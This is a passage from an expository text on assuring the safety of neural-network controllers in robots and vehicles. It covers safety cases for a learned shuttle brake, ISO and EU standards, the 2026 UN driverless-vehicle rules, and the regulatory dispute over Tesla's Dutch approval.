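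Fine-tuning a neural network on a robot also consists of gradient updates, but it can change thousands of weights at once, and no general rule gives a safe range for each weight. Protection usually has to come from outside the network. Hadjiloizou and colleagues used reachable sets to protect their drone while its controller trained in flight. Phan and colleagues used Simplex, in which the backup takes over when the network proposes a potentially unsafe action, and their program retrains the network before returning control to it. They applied this to a ground rover in an obstacle field and to an artificial pancreas. Retraining may correct the fault that caused the switch but introduce another, so the monitor has to stay in place.

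### Freezing, proving or checking

Developers must choose how a controller may change after release. Freezing the weights keeps the evidence about them valid as long as the plant and operating domain stay the same, but the controller can then adjust to damage or ice only in ways its training covered.

A controller whose update rule has been proved safe can adapt within seconds, which could save a damaged aircraft. The proof must cover every sequence of weights the rule can produce, including those caused by noise, delays and saturated actuators. Such a proof is realistic when the rule adjusts a few gains, but much harder when it updates a large network.

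Engineers can check each new version of a controller whatever method they use to train it. The vehicle collects data, and engineers train a copy of the controller elsewhere and install it only if it passes the check. This cannot help with sudden damage. Even the fastest tool in the 2026 verification competition needed 33 seconds for the quadrotor, so engineers could run such a check between flights but not between control steps. If they check many versions, they also need a stricter test.

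A car could combine a frozen camera network, a gain θ that adapts within a proved range, and a filter that enforces |x| ≤ 0.75. However, the adaptive rule must account for the filter and the steering limit. At x = 0.7, the controller with θ = 0.7 outputs an action of -0.49, but the steering delivers only -0.15. The car moves to 0.69 instead of the target of 0.35, and the MIT rule raises θ, although a higher gain cannot make the car steer harder. With γ = 0.5, θ reaches about 1.66, more than twice the right value, by the time the car is near the middle. To avoid this, the program should pause the updates whenever the applied action differs from the controller's output.

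## Safety cases and official approval

Proofs, tests and filters each leave gaps, so someone has to combine their evidence and decide whether it is enough. They do this using a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports each claim. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing on new UN rules by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with requiring every vehicle to reach a single performance figure.

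### A safety case for a learned brake

Suppose a driverless shuttle runs on a fixed route at up to 30 km/h, with all its passengers belted in. A small neural network sets how hard the shuttle brakes, based on the distance to the nearest obstacle and how fast the shuttle is closing on it. One hazard is a car pulling out of a parking space just ahead.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, specifies when the shuttle must avoid such a collision. Let v be the closing speed. The time to collision is the gap divided by v. If the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, the shuttle must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is above

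v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here β is the braking deceleration, assumed to be 6 metres per second squared, ρ is the 0.1 seconds before braking starts, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. At 30 km/h the limit is 0.94 seconds, or a gap of 7.9 metres. If passengers could stand, the regulation would set a lower deceleration, and the limit would be 1.9 seconds.

| Part of the case | Content for the shuttle |
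|---|---|
| Claim | The braking controller is acceptably safe on this route, up to 30 km/h, on dry roads |
| Hazard | The shuttle hits a vehicle that cuts in |
| Requirement | No collision if the time to collision at the cut-in is above v/12 + 0.25 seconds |
| Evidence for the frozen weights | A proof for every speed and gap that the requirement covers; 3,000 clean random simulated cut-ins and 60 on a test track, all with the compiled program |
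| Safeguard | A second radar and a short verified program that brakes fully if the network has not braked in time |
| Withdrawal | New weights, compiler, sensors or route; weaker brakes than assumed; more interventions by the safeguard than the tests predicted; any collision that the requirement rules out |

The table still lacks the argument linking the proof to the claim. The proof supports the claim only if three premises hold: the radar's errors stay within the proof's limits, the brakes deliver 6 metres per second squared, and the shuttle runs the program that the engineers examined. Each premise needs its own evidence. For the third, engineers can record a cryptographic hash of the weights and the compiled program, a short code that changes if the files change. If the engineers have 5 per cent doubt about the proof and about each premise, their total doubt can be as high as 20 per cent.

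Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². The shuttle then needs 10.8 metres to avoid a car, so it hits one that pulls out 9 metres ahead, even though the proof is correct. The regulation applies the same limits in all weather, so the operator cannot relax the requirement when it rains. The safety case therefore has to restrict the shuttle to dry roads, and the shuttle has to detect when a road is no longer dry.

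A complete case would cover many more hazards, including hard braking for an obstacle that isn't there.

### Where the training log belongs

An assessor can't tell from a training log whether a shuttle's network will cause collisions. The log is therefore not enough reason to reject a network whose gradients exploded twice during training and were clipped, or to accept a rival network whose log is perfectly smooth. If the weights are frozen, the shuttle's computer never calculates gradients, so they can't explode on the road.

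The training log is evidence about a different claim, that the developer can produce another controller as good as this one. If three of ten training runs diverged, or if many networks one training update away from the chosen one fail, the safety case should require more tests of the next version.

Engineers can also use the log to decide where to look for faults. Numbers that overflowed in training may overflow again in the vehicle's lower-precision arithmetic, so engineers should run the compiled program on the inputs that caused the overflow. The results of those runs, not the log itself, are evidence about collisions. If a controller keeps learning in service, unstable updates are themselves a hazard, and the safety case needs a requirement that limits them.

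### What the standards cover

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a memory fault that blocks the shuttle's brakes. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D carrying the strictest development requirements. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a network works exactly as built but does not recognise a car in low sun. The EU regulation makes the same distinction, using the terms functional safety and operational safety.

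ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both approaches to AI components in vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists topics that a safety case must address, but it sets no pass mark for performance and prescribes no technology. A developer who follows UL 4600 may therefore still have to persuade somebody that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers the complete installation around it. The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This wording plainly includes a controller that keeps learning, but it is less clear whether it includes a network with frozen weights. A self-evolving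 machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and its manufacturer must make it possible to trace which versions of the safety software were installed.

These texts contain few rules about the training run. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 has no requirements specific to training a neural network. The Machinery Regulation requires some manufacturers to describe their data, development and testing, but does not require them to be able to repeat the training or to use a particular numerical precision. In the 2022 text of the EU driving regulation, the performance requirements and the rules for the manufacturer's documentation do not mention repeatable training or numerical precision. They require the manufacturer to document the data processing if the vehicle uses "continuous learning algorithms".

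The European aviation regulator, EASA, covers the training process in its guidance, an approach it calls learning assurance. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA expects the applicant to keep the training curves and analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, for example against changes in the data or in the random starting weights. This evidence is meant to show that the learning process is repeatable, and a log of exploding gradients is relevant to whether it is. The applicant must also assess steps that may change the model's behaviour, such as storing the weights with fewer digits, and then verify the version that will run on the aircraft.

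An authority that approves cars without a similar review of the training can still judge the finished controller, but it has less basis for judging how much the next version may differ.

### Rules for driverless vehicles

At level 2 of driving automation, called driver assistance, a person supervises the car and remains responsible for it, even if the car steers and brakes by itself. At level 3, the system drives but may prompt a person to take over. At level 4, the car is driverless within a stated domain, so the system performs the whole driving task there and has to handle its own failures.

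In June 2026 the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, test the driving system in simulation and on tracks and roads, fit a data recorder in the vehicle, and monitor the driving system continuously after release. The rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the meeting records in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

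The rules exist in two versions because two treaties cover different groups of countries. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists them as UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation 26, which countries can write into their own law. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the United States, China, the EU, Japan and eight other parties voted for the Global Technical Regulation on 24 June, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits UN Regulation 185 better, because its treaty gives countries six months to object.

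Since 2022, EU Regulation 2022/1426 has covered driverless vehicles in a predefined area or on a fixed route, as well as automated valet parking. A manufacturer must declare that its system is free of unreasonable risk, meaning that it adds no risk compared with manual driving in similar conditions. The authority then assesses the safety argument and its implementation through spot checks, track tests, drives on real roads and simulated faults.

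A footnote to the regulation gives an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this on the road would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred vehicles running day and night, so the authority has to accept an argument that the target is met instead of a measurement. Approval used to cover only small production series, but an amendment in March 2026 removed that limit for automated valet parking, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports.

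China will have a mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 automated driving systems from 1 July 2027. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) describes the standard's benchmark as a qualified and attentive human driver. A level 3 car must check that its driver can take over, and bring itself to the safest possible state if the driver does not respond. China's industry ministry had announced in June that the standard would build on the UN rules and add more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

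The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the road safety agency NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless operation. The American vote for the UN rules does not by itself change this system. At a UNECE meeting in January, the US representative announced only that the country would publish the draft for public comment.

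### Why Tesla needed an exemption

Tesla Assisted Driving, formerly called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is a driver assistance system, so the EU's rules for driverless vehicles do not apply to it. UN Regulation 171, on driver control assistance systems, applies instead. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system in 2026 with exemptions from that regulation.

*ADAS L2 developments*, by two RDW officials (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), explains why such exemptions are necessary. An end-to-end system is one large network that turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. Its designers sometimes cannot constrain it to the regulation's specific limits, and traditional tests are hard to repeat on it.

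Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law allows an exemption for technology that is incompatible with existing rules. The manufacturer has to explain the incompatibility, describe the effects on safety, and prove with test results that the vehicle is at least as safe as the rules require. At first, the approval applies only in the country that grants it. Ford used this route for hands-off driving on motorways before Tesla did, according to RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands*.

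To support its case, Tesla reported internal tests over more than a million kilometres in 17 European countries, according to heise online's *Tesla FSD in the EU*. It also supplied data comparing test cars that used the system with recent Teslas that lacked it. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes how the authority checked Tesla's data collection and analysis and made more than 1,000 test runs of its own. The assessment took over 18 months. RDW concluded that strict monitoring of the driver makes the system at least as safe as other driver assistance. In the weeks after approval, nearly 40,000 cars covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

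### The European Transport Safety Council's objections

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026), a non-profit organisation in Brussels, wrote to transport ministers asking them not to recognise the approval until somebody other than Tesla had shown that the system improves safety and creates no new risks. The letter cites independent research that found no safety benefit from this kind of driver assistance beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires.

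ETSC also worries that drivers pay less attention as a system seems more capable. The US National Transportation Safety Board linked such overreliance to two fatal crashes. Two further US investigations concern red lights and a failure to warn drivers when camera visibility is poor. Dutch drivers have filmed the system crossing solid lines. In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called for the rejection of two speed-related functions.

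Part of this dispute is about the standard of proof. Article 39 requires safety equivalent to that under the existing rules, and RDW compared the system with other driver assistance. ETSC wants evidence of a benefit. RDW could have applied the law correctly even if ETSC is right that nobody has shown that the system saves lives.

ETSC has the stronger argument on overreliance so far. The Dutch figures average about 600 kilometres per car, which is too little to show how attentive people remain after months of uneventful trips. They also measure the driver and the system together. The absence of deaths over 24 million kilometres means little, since human drivers would cause about 0.16 deaths over that distance at the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used. ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* quotes RDW's general manager as saying, "Trust us on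 this, we tested it extensively." RDW's explanation does not define a "relevant incident", and outsiders cannot check the comparison data.

The American investigations are weaker evidence because they concern the US version of the software. If the European version has different weights, it may not have the same faults. Similarly, Tesla's kilometres are evidence for the current version only to the extent that Tesla can show that later changes did not make the software worse.

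Tesla has since changed the system under pressure from France, Germany and other countries. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that Tesla tightened the driver monitoring and lowered the highest speed a driver can set from 50 per cent above the posted limit to 10 per cent above it, or from 75 km/h to 55 km/h where the limit is 50 km/h. The European Commission has asked for further safety-related changes before any EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

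EU countries may vote on whether to approve Tesla's self-driving system on 15 December 2026, after a postponement reported in November by The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. France first opposed the system but announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. A rejection would cancel the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given.

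### Is the public road a laboratory?

In *A Laboratory on the Road* (November 2026), Eriksson argues that Regulation 2022/1426 moves part of the testing of driverless vehicles onto public roads. Authorities cannot fully inspect or verify these vehicles beforehand because some of their behaviour emerges only in real traffic. The regulation therefore restricts where the vehicles may drive and requires scenario tests of the whole system and monitoring after release. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty and that the public become the subjects of an indefinite experiment.

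The regulation supports the factual part of this argument. For example, a manufacturer may depart from the prescribed scenario parameters, such as those for cut-ins, if it documents its own assumptions. Data from vehicles in service must then support those assumptions. Some of the evidence for the safety argument therefore becomes available only after the vehicle is carrying passengers and driving near pedestrians.

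Defenders of the regulation can reply that no other arrangement is possible. Nobody can drive 30 million hours on a test track, and a track would not contain the unexpected situations that matter. Waiting could also mean more crashes if the vehicles turn out to be safer than human drivers. Before the vehicles go on the road, the regulation still requires physical tests, which simulation may not replace, and the authority must judge the remaining risk acceptable.

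This reply justifies monitoring after release and shows that a demand to resolve all uncertainty beforehand would amount to a ban. But it doesn't justify every way of running the experiment. People who share the road with the vehicles cannot opt out, so they have a strong claim to a small first fleet, published results, and conditions under which the vehicles must stop. They also need independent crash investigations. ETSC points out that Europe has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board to conduct them, and argues for treating these crashes like aviation incidents because every car running the same software shares its faults.

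Eriksson writes about driverless vehicles, but Tesla's exemption follows a similar pattern. RDW has increased the required reporting from yearly to monthly, which makes sense only if it expects to keep learning about the system.

### Updates that change the weights

A retrained network can reach thousands of cars overnight. European regulators control such updates mainly by checking the manufacturer's process. Under Regulation 2022/1426, the manufacturer must comply with UN Regulation 156 on software updates and hold a safety management system certificate, which is valid for at most three years. The vehicle's software also carries an identification number linked to the approval. When the vehicle records a collision, an emergency manoeuvre or another listed event, the record must show which software was running.

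That number cannot replace a hash of the weights, because UN Regulation 156 requires the number to change only if an update leads to a new or extended approval. Two cars with the same number can run different weights if the manufacturer has concluded that the difference does not affect the approval.

UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that updates shall not "significantly modify" certified functions without renewed certification. The EU regulation similarly requires a new identification for a component when a software change alters its function for the purposes of the regulation. Neither text treats every change in a network's weights as a change in function. But even one gradient update can change how a network behaves, so the manufacturer has to test the new weights before it can know whether the function has changed.

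Requiring full approval of every update would delay repairs to known faults. A workable compromise is to treat any new weights as a change of function until the manufacturer has repeated a fixed set of proofs and tests on the new compiled program. The authority could agree the tests in advance, keep some scenarios secret so that developers cannot train for them, and reserve full reassessment for updates that fail or that extend the operating domain. For the shuttle, the manufacturer would repeat the proof and the simulated cut-ins for every update, with new random scenarios each time.

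Gouweleeuw and Mostert write that after Tesla's approval, RDW must assess, among other things, how software updates affect the exemptions. If other EU countries accept the Dutch approval, that assessment will matter there too. At a meeting in July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyse the monitoring data for every country that adopts the approval. According to ETSC, RDW answered that if something happened in such a country, it would contact the authorities there and discuss the situation.
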